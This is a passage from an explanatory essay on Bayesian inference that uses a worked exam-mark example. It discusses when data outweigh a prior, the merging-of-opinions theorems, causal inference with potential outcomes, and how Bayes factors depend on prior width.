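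*Fluoride Varnish in a Changing Preventive Environment* (2025) shows how to decide what counts as a large spread by working out what each standard deviation would mean for the treatment. If the standard deviation is 0.25 on the logarithmic scale, 95 per cent of the true study effects lie within a factor of 1.63 of the average. The analysis uses a half-normal prior with scale 0.5 for the standard deviation, which allows considerable variation but makes extreme values improbable.

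Flora can do this for the exam. If σ were 25, about 95 per cent of candidates would fall within 49 marks of μ, which is practically the whole scale. A half-normal prior with scale 12.5 puts a 95 per cent probability on σ being below 25. With two marks, this prior shrinks the interval for σ from 2.5–180 to 2.9–25. With ten, the interval goes from 6.9–18.2 to about 6.9–17.5. The prior matters a great deal when the list is short and almost not at all when it is longer, although the upper limit of 25 for two candidates is close to being Flora's own assumption.

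She might do better with evidence from elsewhere. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) deals with gene regulation, where a relationship may have only a handful of studies. It uses many similar relationships that researchers have measured more often to build a prior for how much studies differ, which also stops the estimated spread from collapsing to zero. An exam board could use its other exams in the same way. If marks on twenty comparable exams had standard deviations between 8 and 13, that would narrow down σ far more than the difference between 48 and 56 can.

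## When it is safe to say that the data have outweighed the prior

In the normal-normal model, "the data have outweighed the prior" can mean that n exceeds the prior sample size κ₀. Flora's N(40, 5²) prior is worth four marks, so the ten observed marks outweigh it. If she had started from N(40, 1²), her prior would have been worth a hundred marks. Even after seeing the marks of everyone who ever sat the exam, which average 52, her posterior mean would be only (100 × 40 + 10 × 52)/110 = 41.1.

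People often say that the data have outweighed the prior without doing this calculation, because they have heard that a prior's influence fades as data accumulate. Three theorems support that idea, and all three would apply even to this more confident Flora if the sequence of marks had been infinite.

### Three theorems about endless data

Doob's consistency theorem implies that a single Bayesian who expects endless data must be certain beforehand of finding the right answer. Suppose that the observations are independent draws from a distribution with parameter θ, and that different values of θ give different distributions. Then, under mild technical conditions, there is a set of θ values with prior probability 1 such that, if the true θ is in the set, the posterior probability of any interval around it, however narrow, tends to 1, except on data sequences that have probability zero under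 that θ. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, gives a version for statements. If endless data would settle a statement, its posterior probability tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except in cases to which the person gave prior probability zero.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem in 1962 about two people who see the same data. If neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, each must be certain that their predictions will converge. Formally, let P and Q be their probabilities for an endless sequence of observations, and let dₙ be the total variation distance between their probabilities for all later observations, given the first n. If every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, then dₙ tends to zero with Q-probability 1. If P and Q give probability zero to exactly the same events, then dₙ also tends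 to zero with P-probability 1.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the shape of the posterior when the parameters have one fixed true value, θ₀. With enough data, people who start with different priors reach nearly the same normal posterior, centred on the estimate that the data alone would give. The theorem requires a fixed number of parameters, a likelihood that varies smoothly with them, and a prior density that is continuous and positive at θ₀. The data must also be able to distinguish θ₀ from other values, and θ₀ must not be at the edge of the possible range. Under these conditions, the total variation distance between the posterior and a normal distribution with variance 1/(n × I), centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, tends to zero in probability. Here I is the Fisher information in one observation, which is 1/σ² for the exam.

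For ten marks, this normal distribution is N(52, 3.16²). Its distance from Flora's actual posterior is 0.45 if her prior was N(40, 5²) and 0.99 if it was N(40, 1²).

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* shows why the Bernstein–von Mises theorem is still needed alongside Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. A sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior watch a simulated coin whose chance of heads is exactly 0.65. Both priors give probability zero to that exact value, and so to the set of all sequences in which the share of heads settles there. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem allows opinions not to merge on a set with probability zero, but the Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers this case.

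The two people's beliefs converge slowly. After 600 tosses, their probabilities of heads on the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but the total variation distance is still 0.23. This distance falls roughly as 5.85/√n, so reducing it to 0.05 would take nearly 14,000 tosses.

### Why Blackwell and Dubins's theorem holds

In the example of Flora and Simon's two coins, Zₙ is the probability that Flora gave to the first n tosses divided by the probability that Simon gave to them. It starts at 1. After six heads in ten tosses it is 0.692, because Simon had thought this result more likely than Flora had.

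1. Simon's best forecast of the ratio is its present value. He gives heads on the eleventh toss a probability of 0.538, which would lower the ratio to 0.566, and tails 0.462, which would raise it to 0.840. The average of these, weighted by his probabilities, is 0.692 again. A process with this property is a martingale.
2. Doob proved that a martingale that never goes below zero settles on a limit, with probability 1. Here the limit is Flora's prior for the true coin divided by Simon's. That is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the 0.4 coin and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the 0.6 coin.
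3. The disagreement depends on how far the ratio still has to move. Specifically, dₙ is Simon's expected distance between Zₙ and its limit, divided by 2Zₙ. After ten tosses he gives a probability of 0.308 to a distance of 1.108 and 0.692 to a distance of 0.492, so he expects 0.682. Dividing by 1.385 gives 0.49, which is exactly the gap between their posteriors for the coin.
4. As the ratio approaches its limit, the expected distance shrinks to zero. After sixty heads in a hundred tosses, the ratio is 0.2005 and dₙ is 0.002.

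The limit requires the condition about events with probability zero. If Flora gave some probability to a third coin that Simon had ruled out, and that coin was the real one, the ratio would grow without bound.

QuantEcon gives the general proof along these lines. It also notes that dₙ does not have to fall at every step, which is why the gap between Flora and Simon could grow over the first ten tosses.

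### Five conditions to check

One can check the main conditions of these theorems before relying on them. The right-hand column assumes that the question is about the process rather than the list.

| Condition | Does observing all of a finite population break it? |
|---|---|
| The data never end | Always |
| The priors allow the same possibilities | Not by itself |
| Everyone uses the same likelihood | Not by itself, but a short list is a poor test of the likelihood |
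| The data can identify the parameter | Sometimes: one year's marks can't identify the variation between years |
| The number of parameters stays fixed | Only if each member adds an unknown of its own |

The last four conditions can fail even with endless data.

If Flora's prior had been uniform between 30 and 50 and the marks continued to average 52, her posterior would concentrate just below 50. Its mean would be about 49.95 after a thousand marks and would never pass 50, while Simon's posterior mean would approach 52.

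Two priors can also cover the same range of proportions even if only one of them gives a particular proportion a probability above zero. In an infinite population of ravens, one person follows Haldane and puts half the prior on the law that all ravens are black, spreading the other half evenly over the other proportions. A second person spreads the whole prior evenly, which gives the law probability zero. After ten black ravens, their probabilities for the law are 0.917 and 0, and after a thousand they are 0.999 and 0.

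The second person is certain that a white raven will eventually turn up, at which point their posteriors would become identical. The first person gives this a probability of only one half. Nielsen proves that it could not be higher, because anyone who gives probability ε to something the other person has ruled out must give at least ε to their posteriors never merging. This conflict doesn't arise for a list of ten ravens, because an even spread over the eleven possible counts gives "all black" a probability of 1/11.

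People who agree on the prior can still disagree about the likelihood. Suppose Flora and Simon both give each coin a probability of 0.5, but only hear the results from a caller. Flora trusts the caller, while Simon is sure that the caller swaps heads and tails. After six calls of "heads" in ten, Flora's probability for the 0.6 coin is 0.69 and Simon's is 0.31. After sixty in a hundred, they are 0.9997 and 0.0003, so more data have widened the disagreement. Yet Flora and Simon still give the same probabilities for what the caller will say next. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns future observations, and people can agree about those while disagreeing about what produces them.

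Identification can fail when two unknowns affect the data only through their sum. Suppose the typical mark is the candidates' typical ability plus the paper's leniency. Flora's prior for ability is N(40, 5²), Simon's is N(60, 5²), and both have N(0, 5²) for leniency. An unlimited number of marks averaging 52 would determine the sum, but Flora would estimate ability at 46 and Simon at 56, and more marks could not reduce this gap of 10. Many questions about causes have the same difficulty. In Nielsen's simpler example, no number of tosses reveals a coin's denomination.

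More data may not outweigh the prior if the number of parameters grows with the number of observations. In step two, the inconsistent examiners' errors had a standard deviation of 5. With the same examiners, Flora now gives each candidate's true mark an independent N(40, 10²) prior, so she learns nothing about one candidate from another. Simon does the same with N(60, 10²). Each new candidate adds one observation and one unknown, so the prior keeps 20 per cent of the weight in every estimate. If the recorded marks average 52, Flora estimates the average true mark at 49.6 and Simon at 53.6, whether there are ten candidates or ten million.

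### When the parameters are infinite in number

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, found failures that are much harder to foresee. They considered estimating the centre of a set of measurements without assuming any particular shape for the errors, which leaves infinitely many unknown parameters. Statisticians often use a Dirichlet process for such problems. This is a prior over whole distributions that is centred on one chosen shape but allows departures of every kind. Diaconis and Freedman showed that even this standard prior can lead to inconsistent estimates, which fail to approach the true value however much data arrives.

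*The second coming of Cauchy*, a blog post, describes a model with an N(0, 1) prior for the centre and a Dirichlet process built around a Cauchy distribution for the errors. Suppose the true centre is 0, but half the errors are close to −10 and half are close to +10. If no two measurements are equal, this prior gives nearly the same estimate of the centre as assuming that the errors are Cauchy.

A Cauchy curve has a narrow peak and very heavy tails, so it fits best with its peak near one cluster and the other cluster in its tail. The best-fitting centres θ minimise (1 + (10 − θ)²) × (1 + (10 + θ)²), which gives θ = ±√99, or about ±9.95. The posterior concentrates near whichever of these is closer to the cluster with more observations so far. Which cluster has more keeps changing, so the posterior keeps moving between the two wrong values and never settles on 0.

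In a published comment on Diaconis and Freedman, Andrew Barron blamed the Dirichlet prior, calling it a poor choice because it gives the data exponentially less probability than any model of independent draws. His argument is a reasonable defence of Bayesian inference in general, but it doesn't help someone who has to recognise a bad prior in advance.

Other examples suggest that it is difficult to say when the data have outweighed the prior. In *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, Freedman and Diaconis (1983) studied unknown distributions over the whole numbers. They found that a prior that leads to the true distribution as data accumulate can stop doing so when a lump of probability on a single distribution is mixed in. Jeffreys and Haldane added such lumps to help people learn general laws.

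A flat prior isn't a safe choice either. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, Diaconis and Freedman (1998) study a model where each subject has an unlimited list of yes-or-no characteristics, and an unknown function of these determines the average response. The prior is a mixture, over k, of priors on functions that use only the first k characteristics. The estimates are consistent for every function if the prior for each k is normal, but "inconsistency is the rule" if it is flat.

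The exam avoids this problem in principle. Whole-number marks from 0 to 100 can take only 101 values, so a distribution of completely unknown shape has a fixed 100 free parameters. But with only ten marks to estimate them, the prior would still largely determine the estimates.

### Why a limit gives no bound at ten marks

The theorems ensure that enough observations will outweigh any given acceptable prior, but no single number of observations is enough for every prior. If Flora's prior is worth ten times as many observations as the population has members, her posterior mean is 41.1 whatever the population's size. Such a prior has a standard deviation of 1 for a population of ten, 0.1 for a thousand and 0.01 for 100,000. A narrower prior would keep her posterior mean even closer to 40. Enough further observations would outweigh any of these priors, but the population has no more members to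 observe.

A bound that holds at a given n must therefore restrict the priors. Diaconis and Freedman (1990), in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, prove one for a die with k sides. They consider Bayesians who all put at least some minimum prior probability on every reasonable region of the possible probabilities for the sides. After n throws, all their posteriors must be concentrated near the observed proportions, to a calculable degree. The bounds hold for every sequence of throws, with no exceptions, even of probability zero.

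The set of priors in step three gives a similar bound for the exam. If the centres are between 40 and 60 and the standard deviations are at least 5, no two estimates of μ differ by more than 5.7 after ten marks have been observed. A board that needs μ to within ten marks can therefore say that the data have outweighed the prior, but a board that needs it to the nearest mark can't. The claim is safe once one has specified the priors, the question and the tolerable error, and has done the calculation for the actual n.

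### Does eventual agreement make Bayesian inference objective?

Subjective Bayesians have used these theorems to explain how science can be objective if anyone may start from any coherent prior. Coherence alone doesn't even determine whether seeing a hundred black ravens should make one more confident that the next will be black, as *Bayesian Epistemology* points out. Leonard Savage, a founder of the subjective school, and two co-authors wrote in 1963 that the approximate merging of opinions is "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'".

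The philosopher John Earman criticised this defence in 1992, partly because the theorems concern the long run and guarantee nothing about any stage that people actually reach.

Another complaint is that convergence happens with probability 1 only according to the person's own probabilities, which Earman called the theorems' "narcissistic character". Clark Glymour had already argued in 1980 that the theorem shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that they will find it. Doob's theorem allows for this failure, because a person can give probability zero to a very large set of possibilities, and the theorem guarantees nothing if one of them is true.

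Nielsen's condition for a Bayesian's probabilities to settle down in every case is that the prior probability of the accumulated evidence stays above some positive number. This is hard to meet when the data are endless. With Flora and Simon's coins, for instance, any particular sequence of n tosses has a probability of at most 0.6ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

The requirement is easy to meet for a finite list, because Flora can give a positive probability to each of the 101¹⁰ possible lists of ten whole-number marks. Earman's second complaint then applies only to her opinions about μ.

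Earman also objected that the theorems rely on countable additivity. For mutually exclusive possibilities that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, this rule requires the probability that one of them is true to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, gives an example of what can happen without the rule. Someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to all ravens being black, then spreads the other 0.5 evenly over the infinitely many points at which the first non-black raven could appear.

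Each point must then have probability zero, or an infinitely small one, although together they have 0.5. Any number of black ravens rules out only finitely many points, which have practically none of the probability, so the probability that all ravens are black stays at 0.5. With only N ravens, the same even spread lets that probability reach 1. After n black ravens it is N/(2N − n), which for ten ravens is 0.67 after five, 0.91 after nine and 1 after ten.

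Some researchers have tried to preserve merging without requiring everyone's opinions to be countably additive. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) turn the Blackwell–Dubins theorem into a definition. They say an opinion has the Blackwell–Dubins property if it merges with every other opinion that gives probability zero to everything the first rules out.

#### The charge of immodesty

In 2013, Gordon Belot argued that the problem is worse than narcissism, because the theorems force Bayesians to be immodest. He considered a person who stays open-minded about a hypothesis concerning an endless sequence of tosses. Whatever the results so far, some further tosses would push her posterior above one half, and others would push it below. Alternating between the two therefore gives a sequence that keeps her changing her mind forever.

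Topology, a branch of mathematics, provides a way to classify a set of sequences as large without using probabilities. By that standard, the sequences on which a Bayesian fails to converge to the truth are typical, yet she must give them a total probability of zero. Belot concluded that the convergence theorems rule out "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that the problem mostly disappears if we consider an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. A Bayesian can then expect to be close to the truth with high probability without being certain of it, so the expectation need not be immodest. Before the exam, Flora's N(40, 5²) prior gives a 55 per cent probability that her estimate will be within two marks of μ after ten candidates, and 96 per cent after a hundred. This seems the right reply for a finite population, but it gives up the guarantee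 of agreement that made the theorems attractive as an account of objectivity.

Adam Elga replied in 2016 that Belot's argument works only against Bayesians who insist on countable additivity. A Bayesian who rejects countable additivity may doubt that her opinions will converge. For example, the person with the evenly spread ravens thinks there is a 50% chance that all ravens are black, and she can work out that, if they are, she will never become more confident of it.

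Nielsen questions a different part of Belot's argument, the assumption that a topological notion of size bears on what it is reasonable to believe. The sequences that mislead the open-minded person may be typical in the topological sense without being at all likely.

#### Convergence as a requirement

Lin regards the evenly spread prior as a mistake, while Elga could accept it as humility. Lin treats convergence to the truth as a basic requirement on posteriors, which constrains the prior through Bayes' rule. In the raven problem, the posterior probability of the true answer must tend to 1 in every possible case. This requirement rules out the evenly spread prior. Earman questioned countable additivity, but Lin derives a limited form of it from the requirement instead of assuming it.

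Rudolf Carnap complained in 1945 that a convergence requirement does not constrain the short run. Lin answers that it does, because it restricts the prior a person uses from the first observation onwards.

The restriction is weak in simple problems, though. Lin's approach excludes people who would never learn, but it still allows people who learn too slowly for the size of their population. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.5 to all ravens being black and thinks that, if they aren't all black, each raven has a one-in-a-million chance of being non-black. This prior satisfies Lin's requirement, but observing a hundred black ravens raises the probability that all are black only from 0.5 to 0.500025. Flora's N(40, 1²) prior would satisfy a similar requirement for μ.

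The choice of prior has more effect when the number of parameters is unlimited. Lin gives the example of fitting an unknown curve with step functions that divide its range into 2ᵏ equal pieces, and cites a theorem from Diaconis and Freedman's 1998 paper. If the prior is uniform within each level of complexity, the prior probability of level k must fall faster than 1/k! for convergence. Lin sees this as a justification for Ockham's razor, a preference for simpler hypotheses that subjective Bayesians are free to ignore.

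### Agreeing only about the next observation

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires agreement about the whole infinite future, including general laws. In 1994 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proposed a less demanding notion, weak merging, in which people need to agree only about the next observation. This is much easier to reach, as the two people with different priors about an endless population of ravens show. After a hundred black ravens, they assign probabilities of 0.990 and 0 to the law that all ravens are black, but 0.9999 and 0.990 to the next raven being black.

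Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, use weak merging to describe the exceptions in more detail. They consider infinite sequences of zeros and ones, and priors that a computer could calculate. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a given prior if it passes every test a computer can carry out for patterns to which the prior gives probability zero. They prove that these are exactly the sequences on which the predictions of someone with that prior merge with those of everyone whose prior is close enough. The result also holds for predictions any fixed number of steps ahead.

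This partly answers the complaint about narcissism, because it replaces "almost surely" with a description of the sequences on which merging happens. But the description still depends on the person's own prior. Huttegger and colleagues acknowledge that being close enough is a substantive condition, because it requires people to share some basic assumptions about the process.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two people disagree about the next observation. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, with the average taken under one person's probabilities. Merging here means that the divergences over all the observations have a finite sum. Two priors are close enough if the expected sum is finite.

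A total can be more useful than a limit, because it restricts how often people can disagree. With priors N(40, 5²) and N(60, 5²) for the exam marks, Flora and Simon's total divergence is 20²/(2 × 5²) = 8. The square of the total variation distance is at most half the divergence, so the squared distances between their predictions add up to at most 4. Their predictions for the next mark can therefore be more than 0.2 apart for at most 4/0.2² = 100 marks. The normal-normal formulas show that they are this far apart for the first twelve. Only ten people sat the exam, so Flora and Simon disagreed by more than 0.2 about every mark before they saw it.

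## Questions that a complete record of values leaves open

If the exam had continued for long enough, Flora and Simon would have come to agree about the typical mark. But even after ten million candidates, their priors would still affect their answers about what caused the marks and how strongly the marks support one hypothesis over another.

### Half of the marks are always missing

Suppose the board chose five of the ten candidates by lot to take a revision course before the exam, and all five took it. Those five scored 37, 50, 56, 59 and 68, an average of 54. The other five scored 41, 44, 48, 53 and 64, an average of 50. The board wants to know whether the course helped.

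Statisticians usually approach this by giving each candidate two potential outcomes, the mark they would get with the course and the mark they would get without it. The effect of the course on a candidate is the difference between the two marks. Nobody can sit the exam both ways, so the board's complete record of its ten candidates contains only ten of their twenty potential marks.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, separate descriptive questions from causal ones. With data on all fifty American states, anyone can calculate how much average earnings differ between states with a high minimum wage and the rest. The effect of the minimum wage on earnings also depends on the unobserved earnings each state would have had under the other policy, so it stays uncertain even though no state is missing.

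The complete list of exam marks shows that the two groups differ by 4 marks, but it does not determine the average effect of the course on the ten candidates. If marks run from 0 to 100, that effect could be as low as −48, if the five who took the course would all have scored 100 without it and the other five would have scored 0 with it. It could be as high as 52 if those two scores were swapped. In step two, completing the list left only one possible value for the mean of the ten marks. The range for the average effect is still 100 marks wide, whatever the size of the population.

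Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, do the same calculation for six units with outcomes between 0 and 1. The true average effect is 0.55, but the data are consistent with anything from −1/6 to 5/6. They point out that choosing by lot doesn't narrow this range, because it makes a large imbalance unlikely but can still put the stronger candidates in one group. Assuming a limit on the imbalance does narrow the range. If the average missing mark with the course is within 5 marks of the average observed mark with the course, and likewise for marks without it, the average effect is between −1 and 9.

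### A correlation that the marks cannot reveal

A Bayesian fills in the missing marks with a model. Let marks have a standard deviation of 10 with the course and 10 without it, and let ρ be the correlation between a candidate's two marks. If ρ = 1, the course changes everyone's mark by the same amount. If ρ = 0, a candidate's mark with the course is no guide to the mark without it. The variance of the individual effects is

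σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations with and without the course. Here it equals 200(1 − ρ), so the standard deviation of the effects is 14.1 if ρ = 0, 4.5 if ρ = 0.9 and 0 if ρ = 1.

Each candidate contributes one mark to the likelihood, and the probability of one mark doesn't depend on ρ. The likelihood is therefore the same for every ρ, so the marks don't directly update the prior for ρ. Ding and Li (2017) add in *Causal Inference* that the marks can still update it indirectly if the prior links ρ to something they give information about, such as the two means.

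Dennis Lindley held that a Bayesian can treat every parameter as identifiable, since a proper prior always leads to a proper posterior. Li, Ding and Mealli (2022), in *Bayesian Causal Inference*, find this unhelpful for ρ because it hides the difference between what we learned from the data and what we assumed. This matters in practice because software will output a posterior for ρ that looks just like the posteriors for the other parameters.

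The next table shows what depends on ρ when the two process means have flat priors. The second row covers the case where the course raises the process mean by exactly 4 marks.

| Quantity | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual effects | 14.1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Share of candidates whom the course harms | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| Posterior standard deviation of the average effect on these ten | 4.5 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
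| Posterior standard deviation of the average effect in the process | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The average effect in the process is the difference between two means, and each group's marks are enough to estimate its own mean. The same is true of the average effect in a subgroup, such as candidates of a certain age. But to estimate the average effect on these ten people, Flora has to guess each candidate's missing mark from the observed one.

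The third row rises with ρ because the lot may put the stronger candidates on the course. If ρ = 1, those candidates would have done just as well relative to the others without it, so their advantage is misleading. Their high marks are specific to taking the course when ρ = 0, and so count as part of its effect on these people. The usual standard error for the difference between two groups is also 6.3 here. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) traces the assumption of a perfect correlation to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who made it in 1923.

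With 1,000 candidates, half of them on the course, the figures in the third row would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, so ρ would hardly matter for the average. The first two rows would not change. If Flora believes that ρ is 0.9 and Simon believes it is 0, they will always disagree about how many candidates the course harms, with Flora saying 19 per cent and Simon 39 per cent.

Even the second row understates how much remains unknown after the marks are observed, because it assumes that the two potential marks are jointly normal. The board can check the shape of each mark's distribution but never their joint distribution. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives a formula for the largest share of people a treatment could harm, given only the two separate distributions. For this course that share is 84 per cent, which would require about five candidates in six to lose a fraction of a mark while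 the others gained about 25 marks.

In *Is the treatment beneficial?*, Dey and Dasgupta (2026) estimate the probability that a treatment helps in a rheumatoid arthritis trial. Their intervals are narrower than the bounds obtained without a model, and they say the improvement comes from the model's structure, not from extra information in the data. They also show that ρ stops mattering when a treatment is overwhelmingly good or bad.

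*How to relate potential outcomes* (2022) suggests measuring the same person under more than one treatment, which might help. The board could set one exam before the course and another after it, but would have to assume that candidates didn't improve just from sitting the first. Without such data, Ding and Li recommend repeating the analysis for values of ρ from 0 to 1. This range leaves out negative correlations, where the people who do best with the course tend to be those who would do worst without it.

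### Does a decision need ρ?

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give an example in which 49 per cent of patients recover with a treatment and 21 per cent recover without it. The treatment might benefit anywhere from 28 to 49 per cent of patients and harm anywhere from 0 to 21 per cent. Dawid and Senn argue that the decision to treat doesn't depend on where in these ranges the true figures lie. They would treat everyone, because no other policy based on the same information produces more recoveries, and they find it hard to see how a method that leads to fewer recoveries could be ethical.

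Dawid had earlier called the table of potential outcomes "metaphysical", the same complaint de Finetti made about parameters. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) accepts the complaint for the relationship between the two outcomes, because no observation could contradict a claim about it. But it rejects the complaint for each outcome taken separately, because data can contradict a claim about average marks with the course.

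Kallus thinks that the number of people harmed matters in its own right. Suppose a company tests a new web page, and half of the users shown each version click on a link. The average effect is zero, but the change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half of the users and lost the other half. Information about the users can narrow this range. Suppose half of the users are younger, and 90 per cent of them click on the old page but only 10 per cent on the new one, while older users do the reverse. Then the change loses between 40 and 50 per cent of all users.

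The disagreement is mainly about whether a gain for one person can make up for a loss to another. The board can ignore ρ if it cares only about the average mark. But if it thinks lowering one candidate's mark is worse than failing to raise another's, it needs to know ρ, and no number of exam results will correct a bad prior for ρ.

### Comparing "exactly 50" with "somewhere around 50"

Now suppose there was no course, and the board designed the paper to have a typical mark of 50 and wants to know whether it succeeded. The ten marks average 52, so the mean of the list is not 50. The hypothesis of interest is instead that μ is exactly 50.

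The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, using densities for continuous values. Multiplying the prior odds between the hypotheses by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. Two people can therefore agree on the Bayes factor even if one started out much more sceptical than the other.

However, the hypothesis that μ is not 50 doesn't give the marks a definite probability until we specify how likely the other values of μ are. Let μ have a normal prior under this alternative, centred on 50 with standard deviation τ.

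1. As in step three, the scatter of the marks around their own mean cancels, so only the observed mean ȳ matters.
2. If μ is exactly 50, ȳ has a normal distribution centred on 50 with variance σ²/n, which is 10.
3. Under the alternative, μ also varies, so the variance of ȳ is τ² + σ²/n. This is 35 if τ = 5 and 2,510 if τ = 50.
4. At ȳ = 52, the density is 0.103 under "exactly 50", 0.064 under the narrower alternative and 0.0080 under the wider one.

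The Bayes factor in favour of "exactly 50" is 1.6 when τ = 5 and 13 when τ = 50. If the board initially gave "exactly 50" a probability of one half, it would now give it 62 per cent with τ = 5 and 93 per cent with τ = 50.

Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, gives a general formula. In terms of the prior weight from step three, w = κ₀/(κ₀ + n), it is

Bayes factor for 50 = (1/√w) × exp(−(1 − w)z²/2)

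where z is the distance from 50 to ȳ in standard errors, here 0.63. The prior weight is 0.286 for τ = 5 and 0.004 for τ = 50. When we were estimating μ, a small prior weight meant that the prior hardly mattered. In the Bayes factor, w is in the denominator, so widening the prior eventually increases the factor without limit. The estimates of μ under the two alternatives are 51.4 and 52.0, only about half a mark apart, while the Bayes factors differ by a factor of eight.

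The wider prior does badly because it spreads its probability over many more averages, which leaves less for those near 52. It gives almost a third of its probability to averages below 0 or above 100, which are impossible. With a flat prior, the Bayes factor has no definite value. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) discusses this as a reason improper priors, which often work well for estimation, cause trouble in tests.

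### The ratio that more members do not remove

The next table assumes larger populations whose marks also average 52.

| Members, all observed | Factor for 50, τ = 5 | Factor for 50, τ = 50 | Second factor ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 13 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000035 | 0.00000033 | 9.2 |

When we divide one Bayes factor by the other, the density under "exactly 50" cancels. What remains is the density of ȳ under the narrower prior divided by its density under the wider one. As n grows, σ²/n shrinks to zero and ȳ settles on μ, so each of these densities approaches the prior's own density at μ. The ratio therefore tends to

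10 × exp(−0.0198(μ − 50)²)

This is 10 if μ is 50 and 9.2 if μ is 52. It would be 1 only if μ were 10.8 marks from 50.

With enough marks, both priors still lead to the same conclusion. After 1,000 marks averaging 52, both Bayes factors are so small that nobody would keep believing in 50. If the 1,000 marks had averaged exactly 50, the factors would be 16 and 158, and both would keep growing with more such marks. A fixed ratio between the two factors doesn't affect the conclusion once both are extremely large or extremely small.

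A finite population may run out before then. After 100 marks averaging 52, the data give slight evidence against 50 under the narrower alternative and moderate evidence for 50 under the wider one. Lovric proves that some widths give opposite verdicts whenever ȳ is more than one standard error from 50. Here ȳ is two standard errors away, and the verdict changes at a prior standard deviation of 7.0. With the original ten marks, ȳ is so close to 50 that the evidence favours 50 at least slightly at every width.

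### Who chose the width?

Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, defend the dependence on the prior. They regard the prior as part of the hypothesis, so changing the prior changes the question and should change the answer. "Probably within ten marks of 50" is a more precise claim than "probably within a hundred", and marks averaging 52 fit it better. On this view, 1.6 and 13 are both correct.

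The objection is that people often choose the width without having any such hypothesis in mind. Lovric quotes the statistician Christian Robert, who wrote in 2016 that the choice of a default scale "involves arbitrariness to a rather high degree". Popular software uses a Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.707 standard deviations, which would be about 7 marks here. In one of Lovric's examples, the mean of 50 observations is two standard errors from the hypothesised value, and this default gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1. A scale of 0.6 favours the alternative and a scale of 1 favours the original hypothesis.

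The defence works for someone who can give a reason for the prior's width. If the board's earlier papers also aimed at 50 and typically missed by about 5 marks, then τ = 5 describes a real alternative, and 1.6 is a useful answer. The prior with τ = 50 is hard to believe for an exam marked out of 100.

It is also hard to believe that μ is exactly 50. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) argues that an exact value can be a good approximation in particle physics, where the prior may be concentrated very close to it. An exam board probably cares only whether μ is close enough to 50, say between 48 and 52. It can read the probability of this from the posterior for μ without putting extra weight on exactly 50. After ten marks, that probability is 48 per cent with τ = 5 and 40 per cent with τ = 50. The difference shrinks towards zero as long as the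 data keep coming.

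## Step five: measure and report the influence that remains

Flora and Simon still estimate μ at 48.6 and 54.3. Suppose the exam board is writing a replacement for the withdrawn paper and will use easier questions if μ was probably below 50. It needs to know how much each answer depends on the person's prior, and whether that matters for the decision. A sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions, can show this in five steps.

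1. Name the target. Here it is μ, the typical mark on the old paper. The mean of the ten marks is 52 under any prior, so it needs no further work.
2. Refit the model under priors that informed people hold. Flora's and Simon's qualify, but Ruth's doesn't, because it rests on a mistake about how the board reports marks. Oke (2026), in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, recommends adding a reference analysis without informative priors, which gives an estimate of 52.
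3. State the prior sample size beside N. Each prior is worth four marks, and the population has ten. Oke also suggests translating a prior into data and examining their source as critically as that of the real data. The board could ask whether it would accept four extra scripts averaging 40 on Flora's word.
4. Report the range of answers, here 48.6 to 54.3, with an interval for each.
5. Say which decisions change within that range. Flora gives a probability of 70 per cent to μ being below 50, while Simon gives 5 per cent, so they would write different papers. Both are more than 99 per cent sure that μ is above 40, so they would agree about any decision that depends only on that.

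It also helps to know how far an assumption has to move before the decision changes. Viele (2026), in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, calls this a tipping-point analysis. If Flora's prior stays centred on 40, it must be worth more than two marks to bring her estimate below 50. In step three, a prior based on last year's results alone was worth 1.4 marks, which would put her estimate at 50.5. So the board should ask Flora what she knows about this particular paper.

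### Twenty countries and two explanations

Union density is the percentage of a country's workforce that belongs to a union. In 1991 Michael Wallerstein and John Stephens disagreed in print about why it varies so much between industrial democracies. Wallerstein thought a larger labour force leads to lower density. Stephens thought density rises with economic concentration, the extent to which a few large firms dominate the economy.

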